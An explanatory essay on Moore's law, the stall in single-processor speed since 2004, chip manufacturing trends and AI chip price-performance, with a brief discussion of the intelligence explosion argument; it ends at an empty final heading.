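# Does growth in computing hardware speed up technological progress, now that serial speed has stalled?

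## What do Moore's law, clock speed and computing power each measure?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a processor, the chip that runs programs, contains a great many of them. The Intel 4004, the first processor on a single chip, came out in November 1971 with 2,300 transistors, according to Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues in *CPU DB*, an article on Stanford's database of processors. AMD's Epyc processor of 2017 had 19 billion, according to Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*. That is about 23 doublings in about 46 years, or roughly one every two years.

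For most of that time, each new generation of processors also ran programs much faster than the one before. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) puts the improvement at more than 50% a year from 1985 to 2004. After 2004, transistor counts kept rising, but the speed of a single processor grew far more slowly, mainly because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. A buyer today gets far more computing for the money than in 2004, but a task whose steps must run one after another has not sped up as much.

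People disagree about how much this matters. Many accounts of technological progress claim that growth in computing drives progress in general, and some forecasts of artificial intelligence expect better hardware to make AI improve at an accelerating pace. Whether those arguments hold depends partly on which kind of growth they rely on, which is often unclear when people use the name "Moore's law".

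### One task sooner, or more tasks per hour

A processor works in time to a clock, an electrical signal that pulses at a fixed rate. Each pulse is a clock cycle, and clock speed is the number of cycles per second (one gigahertz is a billion). During these cycles the processor carries out instructions, small operations such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory.

A processor works somewhat like a knitter keeping time with a metronome. The beat is the clock, and each stitch is an instruction. The pattern is a thread, a sequence of instructions that belong in a set order. The knitter is a core, a part of the chip that can run a thread by itself. Early processors had one core, and current ones have many.

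Three numbers fix how long a core needs for a program, and the National Research Council treats them as the basic components of raw performance:

time = instructions in the program ÷ (instructions per cycle × cycles per second)

Knitting a sweater of 30,000 stitches at one stitch per beat and 60 beats a minute takes 500 minutes. Doubling the tempo, making two stitches per beat, or using a pattern with half the stitches would each alone cut that to 250 minutes. The 4004 ran at up to 740,000 cycles per second and completed 60,000 instructions per second, or about 12 cycles per instruction. Later cores could finish several instructions per cycle. IBM's Power 7 had a peak of six, but on many real programs such cores averaged only slightly more than one.

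That gap exists partly because some instructions depend on the results of others. An instruction that adds *b* and *c* cannot start until earlier instructions have produced *b* and *c*. Similarly, each row of knitting hangs from the loops of the row below, so nobody can knit row 50 before row 49. But four knitters can make the front, back and two sleeves of a sweater at the same time, then sew them together. A fifth knitter would not get that sweater finished any sooner, but could start on the next customer's.

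"Faster" can therefore mean two things. Latency is the time one task takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of tasks finished per hour. Ten knitters who each take 500 minutes to make a sweater finish ten sweaters in that time, but the first customer still waits 500 minutes. The processor industry's standard tests measure latency and throughput separately. In the latest edition, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC, 2026) sorts 52 test programs into "speed" suites, which compare the time a computer needs for single tasks, and "rate" suites, which measure work done per unit of time.

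Serial speed is how fast one chain of steps runs when each step needs the result of the one before. Engineers measure it as single-thread performance, but the scores can also reflect the use of several cores and improvements in software. The 2026 speed suites use multi-threading more than earlier ones did, so a good speed score may come from several cores sharing one task. Danowitz and colleagues report that in older tests, too, testers often left on a setting that automatically spreads a program over several cores. They also found that scores on one test program, Libquantum, rose 18-fold through better compilers (the software that translates programs into instructions) with no change to the hardware. Rupp attributes most of the recent gains in measured single-thread performance to compilers of this sort. Published figures for serial speed are therefore more likely to overstate hardware gains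 than to understate them.

### What Moore counted

In 1965, Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, considered how many components (transistors and other parts) a manufacturer should put on one chip to minimize the cost of each component. Adding components makes each one cheaper because they share the same silicon and package. But it also raises the chance that a flaw ruins the whole chip, and beyond some point the scrapped chips cost more than the added components save. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the cheapest point at 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and he extrapolated to 65,000 by 1975. He based the trend on only five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the law's origin.

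In discussing heat, Moore wrote that shrinking the parts of a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit of area. This is a separate claim about physics, which engineers later called Dennard scaling, and it could fail while the number of components kept doubling.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, looked at where the growth had come from. Annual doubling since the single transistor of 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase. *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributes a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines. Together these give 640, which leaves a factor of about 100 for what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface. That last source was nearly exhausted. Moore thought it might yield another factor of four at most, so he expected the pace to slow by the end of the decade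 to "a doubling every two years, rather than every year". People now call this slower version Moore's law, a name that came from the engineer Carver Mead. According to the Computer History Museum, the industry organised its work around keeping up with the prediction, which helped to make it true.

The term's meaning has since drifted. Intel's *Press Kit* says the doubling comes "with minimal rise in cost", which brings price back into the definition. The National Research Council gives the doubling period as 1.5 to 2 years. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes the law as a doubling of "hardware capacities", which could mean almost any measure of a computer. In his 2020 Nintil essay *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet*, José Luis Ricón concludes that no one meaning is obviously more valid than the rest. That may be fair as history, but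 the narrow meaning is much more useful for an argument about progress, because a count of transistors leaves open what designers do with them.

### Five quantities under one name

Designers used to turn more transistors into more speed. *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, a set of teaching notes from Gustavus Adolphus College, gives the rough arithmetic. Doubling the transistors once allowed 1.4 times as many instructions per cycle and a clock 1.4 times as fast, so one thread ran about twice as fast. More recently, designers kept the clock speed the same after a doubling, because raising it would have increased power use, and used the extra transistors to double the number of cores. That doubles peak throughput but leaves the speed of a single thread roughly unchanged.

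Clock speed is a poor guide to single-thread performance too. Ricón compared a Pentium 4 running at 3.2 gigahertz with a much later Intel chip, the i9-9900KS, running at 5 gigahertz, or 1.6 times the clock speed. On the same benchmark, one core of the newer chip scored 9.2 times as high, and all its cores together scored 44 times as high. All three ratios are valid measures of how much faster the newer chip is. Performance can also rise by less than clock speed. Fetching a number from main memory took more than 100 clock cycles in most computers when the National Research Council reported in 2011, and a program that spends its time on such fetches gains little from a faster clock.

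Total computing power, the number of operations per second across all processors, can grow without any processor getting faster. Supercomputers are the clearest example. The number of cores in the world's top-ranked machine rose from 140 to 10.6 million in about two decades, an increase of roughly 76,000 times (Hatfield 2019, *Supercomputer trend data*).

Price-performance is computing power per dollar of hardware. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it as calculations per second for each inflation-adjusted dollar spent on a GPU (graphics processing unit). GPUs do many calculations at once and are the main hardware for training AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, compares Nvidia's recent GB300 chip with its P100 from 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well,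 so each dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Such figures need some caution, since those from Our World in Data are theoretical peaks, and the National Research Council remarks that a peak rate "gives a computer's speed when it is doing nothing".

| What grows | In the workshop | What can stand still, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor count | More needles and tools | Clock speed, if designers use the transistors for extra cores |
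| Clock speed | A quicker metronome | Single-thread performance, if the program mostly waits for memory |
| Single-thread performance | One sweater ready sooner | Clock speed, if the core completes more instructions per cycle |
| Total computing power | More stitches per minute from all knitters together | Single-thread performance, if the owner adds more of the same processor |
| Price-performance | More stitches per minute for each dollar of equipment | All of the other four, if the same chip simply gets cheaper |

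### Two inferences from better hardware

The first inference is that more hardware brings faster technological progress. The National Research Council describes a version of this as a "virtuous cycle" in which better computers make people more productive and allow new products, and sales of those products pay for the next round of better computers. Its history of computer performance identifies two benefits. Some computations finish soon enough to be useful. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's weather is worthless if it takes 24 hours to compute but valuable if it takes 12. Other computations become affordable enough to be worth buying. Spreadsheets would not have become widely used if each had needed a million-dollar mainframe.

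The stall in serial speed threatens the forecast, which depends on latency, unless programmers can divide the atmosphere into regions and give each one to a different processor. It hardly affects the spreadsheet, which depends on price. Research has both kinds of need. A scientist who must see the result of one simulation before choosing the next needs a short turnaround time, while a laboratory with a thousand unrelated compounds to test on a computer can use a thousand slow processors. The decades since 2005 are therefore a fair natural test. Progress in the fields that use computers most should have slowed if it depended mainly on serial speed, but not if it depended on total computing power or its price.

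The second inference is that an AI running on improving hardware would itself improve ever faster. It comes from an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better machine, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) had already argued that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could start designing its successor.

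Good's argument depends only on a machine being good at design, not on any hardware trend. The hardware version adds that the designer runs on chips that keep improving, so each generation of designers finishes its work sooner than the last. Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, and computers in general to have perhaps a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse rate. Even so, he thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", because the brain does so much at once, although he allowed that reliable components might make this unnecessary.

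Most writers on the intelligence explosion take "ever faster" growth to mean that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Thorstad points out that if machine intelligence instead doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would still take twenty years, and the percentage growth per year would never change. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom have defended the intelligence explosion hypothesis at length, but Thorstad argues that their case does not support growth with ever-shorter doubling times.

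The stall in serial speed matters because it could affect the time between doublings. Suppose that a group of AI systems designs the chips on which its successors will run. If the new chips run each system twice as fast, the next round of design could take half as long, and the intervals would shrink without any further assumption. If the new chips only run twice as many systems at the old speed, the round gets shorter only as far as the work can be divided, and beyond that point extra systems don't help. The history of single processors does not directly show which case applies to AI, because the computation inside one AI system may itself divide among many cores. Hardware that no longer makes one thread faster could then still make one AI faster.

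## Why did single processors stop getting much faster?

Single processors stopped getting much faster mainly because of heat. A transistor gives off a little heat every time it switches, so a faster clock makes a hotter chip. For decades manufacturers offset much of that heat by lowering the voltage as they shrank the transistors, but by the early 2000s they could hardly lower it any further. Meanwhile, slow memory and a shortage of instructions that could run in parallel had reduced the benefit of a faster clock.

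### How shrinking paid for a faster clock

In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and colleagues worked out what happens to a transistor when a manufacturer shrinks all of it in proportion. A transistor switches when charge flows onto or off its gate, a small electrode that sits on a thin insulating layer. Capacitance is the amount of charge the gate holds per volt. Moving that charge takes energy proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so the power that goes into switching is roughly

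power per transistor = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Only some of a processor's transistors switch in any one cycle. Danowitz and colleagues treat the share that switches as a property of the design that doesn't change when the transistors shrink.

Suppose that a manufacturer divides every dimension of the transistor, and the voltage, by a factor *k*. The results follow in five steps, which *Lecture 4* of the VLSI Systems Center at BGU sets out as a table:

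1. Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer. The area falls by *k*² and the thickness by *k*, so capacitance falls by *k*.
2. The current through the transistor falls by *k*, as the voltage does, so its resistance (voltage divided by current) stays the same.
3. Switching time is proportional to resistance times capacitance. It falls by *k*, so frequency can rise by *k*.
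4. Power per transistor changes by 1/*k* × 1/*k*² × *k*, which equals 1/*k*².
5. Each transistor covers 1/*k*² of its former area, so *k*² times as many fit in the same space. Power per unit area does not change.

This is Dennard scaling, which gave designers more transistors and a faster clock with each shrink without making the chip hotter. If the voltage stays fixed, the same gains make the chip hotter. The table shows a typical shrink, with *k* at about 1.4.

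| Change after one shrink | Voltage falls by *k* | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

At a fixed voltage, heat doubles with every shrink if clock speed keeps rising. After three shrinks, a chip that gave off 50 watts would give off 400 from the same area. Even if clock speed stays constant, heat rises by 40% per shrink unless designers save energy in some other way. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard's rules, ever more transistors would eventually melt the chip. Transistor counts have still kept rising since the rules failed, partly because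 designers can run the extra transistors more slowly or leave some idle.

The voltage stopped falling because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that threshold. Lowering the supply voltage therefore means lowering the threshold too. But leakage rises roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt the threshold falls, and it wastes power in every idle transistor on the chip. Current also escaped through the transistors' most critical parts, which by 2004 were only five or six layers of atoms thick, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), a summary of a New York Times report.

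Danowitz and colleagues estimate that leakage power is around 30% of switching power in a well-optimised design. Rambus, a chip technology company, reports that neither the threshold voltage nor the supply voltage can fall any further, so a new generation of chips cannot deliver its full potential performance on the same power as the last.

### Why Intel gave up on a faster clock

Real chips had never followed Dennard's rules closely. Processor makers stayed at 5 volts until transistor features shrank to about 0.6 micrometres, because other chips commonly used 5 volts and heat was not yet a concern. After that, they lowered the voltage more slowly than the features shrank.

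Designers also raised clock speeds much faster than the rules allowed by using pipelining, which splits each instruction into stages and works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. The clock can run faster because each stage does less work. The Intel 80386 of 1985 had two stages, and the Prescott version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that if clock speeds had risen only as much as transistor speeds, processors in 2012 would have run at around 500 megahertz.

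The extra speed took a lot of power. From the 80386 to a Pentium 4, features shrank 16-fold, but voltage fell only about fourfold, and clock speed rose 200-fold. Under Dennard's rules, the voltage would have fallen to about 0.3 volts and the clock speed would have risen 16-fold. Putting the real figures into the power formula gives a 200-fold increase in power per unit area. The measured increase up to 2005 was about 32-fold, because designers found ways to save energy, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. Danowitz and colleagues found that these savings had since levelled off.

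In May 2004 Intel dropped Tejas, the planned next Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a similar chip for servers, and said it would ship chips with two cores in 2005 (Semiconductor Digest, *Intel drops products, refocuses on "dual core"*, 2004). R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* links the decision to power consumption and to continued trouble making high-frequency processors in Intel's new 90-nanometre process. Bernard Meyerson, chief technologist of IBM's systems and technology group, told the New York Times that "classical scaling is dead".

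Two cores made sense because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. Power then rises with roughly the cube of the frequency, as Ricón's Nintil essay explains, so running one core 20% faster takes about 73% more power. Two cores at 80% speed take about the same power as one at full speed (2 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.02), and they can do up to 1.6 times as much work if the software can use both. Better cooling doesn't help much. Ricón notes that even with liquid nitrogen, processors only reach about 9 gigahertz. Signals also take time to travel along a chip's wires, and the clock can't run faster than the slowest path allows.

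### Dependent instructions and slow memory

A core can also get faster by completing more instructions per cycle. But even when it scans ahead in a program, it finds few independent instructions to run at the same time.

Branches make it harder to find instructions that a core can work on at the same time. A branch is an instruction that determines which instructions come next, for example whether to repeat a loop. The core predicts the outcome and starts work on the likelier path instead of waiting. If the prediction is wrong, the core has to discard that work, which wastes time and energy. Suppose a core has 60 instructions in progress and every fourth one is a branch. To have a 90% chance of predicting all 15 branches correctly, it must predict each one with 99.3% accuracy.

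Making a core more elaborate therefore brings diminishing returns. Under Pollack's rule, an engineering rule of thumb, performance grows with the square root of a design's complexity. Danowitz and colleagues checked this against their database after removing the effect of faster transistors. They found that performance rose with the number of transistors to the power of 0.37, so doubling the transistors made a processor only about 29% faster.

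Memory limits both approaches. When the processor's clock speeds up, a fetch from main memory still takes about the same number of nanoseconds, so it takes more clock cycles. If a program spends half its time computing and half waiting for memory, doubling the clock speed cuts its running time by only a quarter.

Chips reduce the time spent waiting for memory by using caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. Danowitz and colleagues use an empirical rule that the share of fetches that miss the cache is inversely proportional to the square root of the cache's size. When the clock speed doubles, each miss takes twice as many cycles. To keep the share of time spent waiting the same, the chip needs half as many misses, and therefore a cache four times as large.

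Recent test results suggest that memory now matters more than clock speed. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* fitted a model to 9,161 results from the 2017 edition of SPEC's integer tests, which measure work with whole numbers. In the model, doubling the memory bandwidth (the amount of data that memory can deliver per second) raises the score by about 65%, while doubling the clock speed raises it by only about 15%. The title is slightly overstated, since clock speed still has some effect. The model probably also overstates the effect of memory. It groups processors by family name, and one name can cover several generations, so some of the gain it attributes to faster memory may come from newer cores.

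### From 52% a year to about 11%

To separate how much of the earlier growth in processor performance came from manufacturing and how much from design, Danowitz and colleagues measured raw transistor speed. They used the delay of a standard small circuit, an inverter driving four identical inverters, which technology papers often report. If that delay halves from one manufacturing process to another, they assume that an old processor rebuilt in the new process would run twice as fast. They attribute any further gain to design and software.

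Manufacturing and design improvements made processors faster by nearly equal factors, across 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. Design and software alone made processors about a hundred times faster between the 80386 and the early 2010s. Transistors kept getting faster after clock speeds stalled around 2000. Designers used the faster transistors to do more work in each stage of a shorter pipeline, which takes less energy than running a very fast clock.

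Single processors improved more slowly after 2004, as the programmer Jeff Preshing shows in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012). Preshing collected 5,052 SPEC integer results for 715 processor models. To limit the distortion from compilers that spread a program over several cores, he removed the six test programs that gained most from this. Mainstream processors became 28 times as fast between 1996 and 2004, or 52% faster each year. Chips along the later trend improved by about 20% a year, from a Pentium 4 that scored 8.1 in February 2004 to a Pentium G850 that scored 31.7 in June 2011. Had the earlier rate continued, the 2011 score would have been around 170.

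The Pentium G850 scored nearly four times as high as the Pentium 4, even though its clock was slightly slower (2.9 gigahertz against 3.2), so the whole gain came from getting more done per cycle. Preshing drew the trend line by eye, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the break in 2004 is far too large for that to explain it.

Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fits a separate growth rate to each edition of the SPEC integer tests. The rate falls from 26.2% a year for the 1992 edition to 14.2% for 2000 and 10.5% for 2017. The early rates are well below Preshing's, possibly because Preshing followed mainstream chips, which were catching up with expensive workstations. Still, the growth rate falls by about 60% in both analyses.

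This series is hard to extend past 2026 because SPEC's new speed tests rely more on multi-threading. Geekbench, another widely used set of tests, still includes a single-core score. According to *Apple M1 to M6 benchmarks* (2026), Apple's basic M6 computer chip scores 4,004 on one core, against 2,191 for the M1. The M1 came out in late 2020, so the 83% gain averages about 11% a year. The score for all cores together rose 2.6-fold. Timm's *Benchmarks*, a comparison on the German site ComputerBase, uses a different test and shows a 12% single-thread gain in one generation, from 733 for the M5 to 823 for the M6.

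Apple's phone chips have improved slightly faster. Tom's Hardware's *Apple's A20 Pro shatters Geekbench 7 single-core record* reports single-core scores of 2,405 for the A16 of 2022 and 4,006 for the A20 Pro of September 2026, a gain of about 14% a year. The A20 Pro score comes from an early submission and may not match the phones on sale. If it holds up, the chip beats leading desktop processors from Intel and AMD by up to 32% on a single thread.

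| Chips and test | Period | Growth per year | Time to double | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream PC chips, SPEC | 1996–2004 | 52% | 1.7 years | Preshing |
| Mainstream PC chips, SPEC | 2004–2011 | 20% | 3.7 years | Preshing |
| Pentium 4 to Core i9-9900KS, Geekbench | 2004–2019 | 16% | 4.8 years | Nintil |
| Processors in SPEC's 2017 edition | since 2017 | 10.5% | 6.9 years | Shape of Code |
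| Apple M1 to M6, Geekbench 7 | 2020–2026 | 11% | 6.7 years | *Apple M1 to M6 benchmarks* |
| Apple A16 to A20 Pro, Geekbench 7 | 2022–2026 | 14% | 5.4 years | Tom's Hardware |

### What still improves

Between the A16 and the A20 Pro, the score rose by 67% and the clock speed by 42%, from 3.46 to 4.93 gigahertz, so work per cycle rose by only about 17% in four years. Phone chips started from lower clock speeds than desktop chips and have been catching up, so this is not a return to the old way of making processors faster. Intel's i9-9900KS could already run at 5 gigahertz in 2019. La Rocco reports in *Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 im Benchmark* that a rival phone chip from Qualcomm now reaches that speed too. Because power rises so steeply with frequency, phone chips probably cannot keep raising their clock speeds for long. Their performance growth has already slowed from about 31% a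 year between 2013 and 2019, Ricón's estimate for iPhone chips from the 5s to the 11 Pro Max.

Other gains come from changes inside and around the core. Danowitz and colleagues mention extra execution units (the circuits that carry out instructions) and memory controllers on the chip. Shape of Code credits faster memory and larger caches for most of the improvement since 2007. Compilers also contribute, and designers are still finding improvements. AMD's next server cores may do 24% more work per cycle than the last ones, according to leaked results in Tom's Hardware (*Leaked 256-core Zen 6c EPYC CPU destroys Zen 5*). But Ricón points out that many such improvements work only once. Branch prediction, for example, cannot exceed 100% accuracy.

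Paying more for a computer no longer buys much serial speed. Preshing found that until 2002, a workstation costing $10,000 or more could be up to eight times as fast as a mainstream computer on calculations with decimal numbers. Within one generation of Apple's current chips, single-core scores differ by only about 7% between the cheapest and the most expensive. A buyer who pays more gets more cores and a bigger graphics processor.

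Growth in single-thread performance has slowed severely, but it has not stopped. Some engineers describe a plateau, which is a fair word for desktop clock speeds. A chart by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson, cited by the chip-design software company Cadence, shows performance growing by 2–3% a year in its last era, "end of the line". At 3%, Apple's M6 would have been about 19% faster than the M1, rather than 83%. Apple's chips are among the best available, so they may overstate the industry's progress, but the SPEC results since 2017 come from many manufacturers and also show growth of around 10% a year. Ricón's comparison gives a 9.2-fold gain from 2004 to 2019, and seven more years at 11–14% would bring the total to roughly 20-fold. At the pace of 1996 to 2004, the gain over the same 22 years would have been about 10,000-fold.

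## Is Moore's law still running, and what does it deliver now?

Manufacturers still fit more transistors on a chip with each new process node (a generation of manufacturing technology), but at the current pace density takes about ten years to double, up from two. Transistors have also stopped getting much cheaper, and on the newest nodes their cost is probably rising. AI chips' performance per dollar still grows about 49% a year, mainly because designers get more arithmetic out of each transistor.

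### What a new node brings

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started volume production on its N2 node in late 2025. The next full node, A14, should follow in 2028. TSMC (2025) announced that A14 would offer up to 15% more speed than N2 at the same power, or up to 30% less power at the same speed, with over 20% more logic density. The names are marketing labels that suggest 2 and 1.4 nanometres, though no part of the chip has that size.

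These figures have largely held up. TSMC's paper for a December 2026 conference gives 10–15% more speed or 25–30% less power, and about 20% more density for the chip as a whole (IT之家, *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节*, 2026). *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports 14% more speed or 23% less power than N2P, an improved version of N2. By July 2026, TSMC's test chips had reached nearly 90% of their target performance, and the company expected mass production in the second half of 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*).

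The 20% rise in density over the three years between N2 and A14 is equivalent to a doubling every 11 years. Doubling every two years would raise density 2.8-fold in that time. The two earlier steps were also small. N2 is about 15% denser than N3E, the node before it, and the step from N5 to N3 made chips about 27% denser. Together, the three steps multiply density by about 1.75 between 2020, when N5 entered production, and 2028, whereas doubling every two years would multiply it by 16. The total is rough because each figure assumes a slightly different mix of circuits.

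The nodes in between bring smaller gains. A16, which moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, is 8–10% faster and 8–10% denser than N2P, according to the VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026). A design made on A13, due in 2029, takes up 6% less area than on A14, according to TSMC (2026).

Heat still forces designers to choose between speed and power. If a designer fits 20% more transistors into the same area and keeps the old clock speed, each transistor uses 25–30% less power, so the chip gives off 10–16% less heat. If the designer takes the extra speed instead, each transistor uses as much power as before, so the chip gives off about 20% more heat.

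Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, and a chip can be no larger than the area that a printing machine exposes at once, called a reticle. The largest AI chips are close to that limit, so manufacturers join several chips in one package. TSMC makes packages with an area of 5.5 reticles and plans to make 14-reticle packages in 2028, each with about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. The number of transistors per package could therefore keep doubling every two years for a while, but buyers have to pay for the extra silicon.

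### Why memory cells barely shrank

Processors keep their caches in SRAM (static random-access memory), which usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) found that the cell did not shrink between TSMC's N5 and N3E nodes, covering 0.021 square micrometres on both.

The article works through the effect on an imaginary chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM:

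| Node | Whole chip | SRAM | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 | 255 mm² | 45 mm² | 18% |
| N5 | 56 mm² | 12.6 mm² | 22% |
| N3 | 44 mm² | 12.6 mm² | 29% |

Logic kept shrinking partly because engineers redesigned standard cells, the ready-made blocks used to build logic circuits, to need fewer wires and less empty space. An SRAM cell has much less space to trim because manufacturers had already packed its six transistors about as tightly as the process allowed. Those transistors also have to match closely, since a badly matched cell can lose its stored bit, and random differences between them matter more as they shrink.

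TSMC's SRAM cell shrinks by about a fifth in the eight years from N5 to A14, but reports disagree about when it started shrinking again. 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026) gives a cell area of about 0.021 square micrometres from N5 through N2 and below 0.017 on A14, a cut of over 19%. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives about 0.0175 for N2, which would leave a further cut of only about 3% on A14.

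This matters for speed as well as cost, because processors rely on caches to avoid waiting for main memory. If caches don't shrink, a designer who wants a larger one has to take space from logic or pay for a bigger chip.

### Stacking transistors

The Belgian research institute imec publishes a roadmap that much of the chip industry follows. Its 2026 edition runs to 2041 and shows density rising mainly through shorter standard cells. A cell's width depends on the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) and TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) give the main dimensions. The last column is the gate pitch multiplied by the cell height.

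| Node | Year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Logic density compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

The result for A14 agrees with TSMC's own figure. By 2038 density would be 3.2 times that of N2, a doubling about every seven years. If density doubled every two years, it would reach 64 times that of N2 over the same period.

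Gate pitch hardly changes after A10, a node due around 2030, so most of the gain in density has to come from reducing cell height. Logic circuits use n-type and p-type transistors, which normally sit side by side with a gap between them. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one type on top of the other. This removes the gap from the cell's height, as imec's *CFET to complete the nanosheet family in the logic technology roadmap* explains. Intel's experiments with CFETs have shrunk logic circuits by 30–50%.

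CFETs are still far from mass production. TSMC has demonstrated a test circuit of about 1,000 transistors, according to TrendForce, while a large processor needs many billions. imec once expected CFETs late this decade, but the 2026 roadmap puts them in the early 2030s. The roadmap also relies on moving the power wiring to the back of the chip and on more precise printing machines.

imec's answer to the SRAM problem is to stop making everything on the same node. A chip would become a stack of layers, with the newest and most expensive process only for dense logic and a cheaper one for caches. This could put much more memory close to the processor, even if the memory cells themselves hardly shrink.

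### Transistors no longer get cheaper

Moore's original argument was about the minimum cost per component, and by that measure the trend ended long before density stalled. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google found the cost of a transistor had stayed flat or risen since TSMC's 28-nanometre process entered mass production in 2012. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, had reached a similar conclusion in 2014.

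Transistors appear to be getting more expensive at the newest nodes. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make on N5 and will cost about $11 on A16. His cost model is proprietary, and the plausible range for A16 runs from the high single digits to the low teens of dollars. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is about the exact figure.

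Reported prices for wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips, also suggest that transistors are becoming more expensive. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives $18,000–20,000 for a wafer at 3 nanometres, about $30,000 at 2 nanometres (N2) and up to $45,000 at 1.6 nanometres (A16). N2 fits only about 15% more transistors on a wafer than N3E, a 3-nanometre process, so each transistor costs 30–45% more. Moving to A16 would raise the price per transistor by up to another 36–39%. These are press reports of what TSMC charges, which includes its profit, so they don't show how much production costs have risen.

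Part of the increase comes from more expensive factories. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost roughly $16 billion for N5 and costs $28–30 billion for N2 and A16. Manufacturers can also reuse less of their old equipment, because the newest transistors and back-side power wiring need different machines.

### Why AI chips still give more for the money

From 2023 to 2025, the peak performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculated this by dividing the combined peak performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, slightly faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

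Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. A period that started or ended between generations could give a very different rate.

Other estimates are lower:

| Hardware | Growth in performance per dollar, per year | Time to double |
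|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold 2023–2025, weighted by spending | 49% | 1.7 years |
| AI hardware, 2024 estimate | about 30% | 2.6 years |
| 470 GPUs released 2006–2021, 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
| GPUs used in machine learning, 32-bit | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Top GPUs, 32-bit | 26% | 3.0 years |

The 2024 estimate is from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, and the last three are from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*.

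Much of the difference comes from numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. The three GPU rates in the table count only calculations with 32-bit numbers, as does the series from Our World in Data. AI models can work with much less precise numbers, so designers have devoted more of the chip to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which a 32-bit series does not count. The spending-weighted series uses each chip's fastest format and gives more weight to the chips that people buy. A scientist whose simulation needs 32-bit numbers should therefore expect growth closer to 30% a year than to 49%.

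Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but the gap partly reflects Nvidia's profit margin, because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners and what customers pay Nvidia. Bajarin puts gross margins on GPUs in the mid-70s percent, so a GPU costs roughly a quarter of its price to make. Competition could therefore raise performance per dollar considerably by lowering prices, even if the technology didn't improve.

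### Where the gain came from, and what can be repeated

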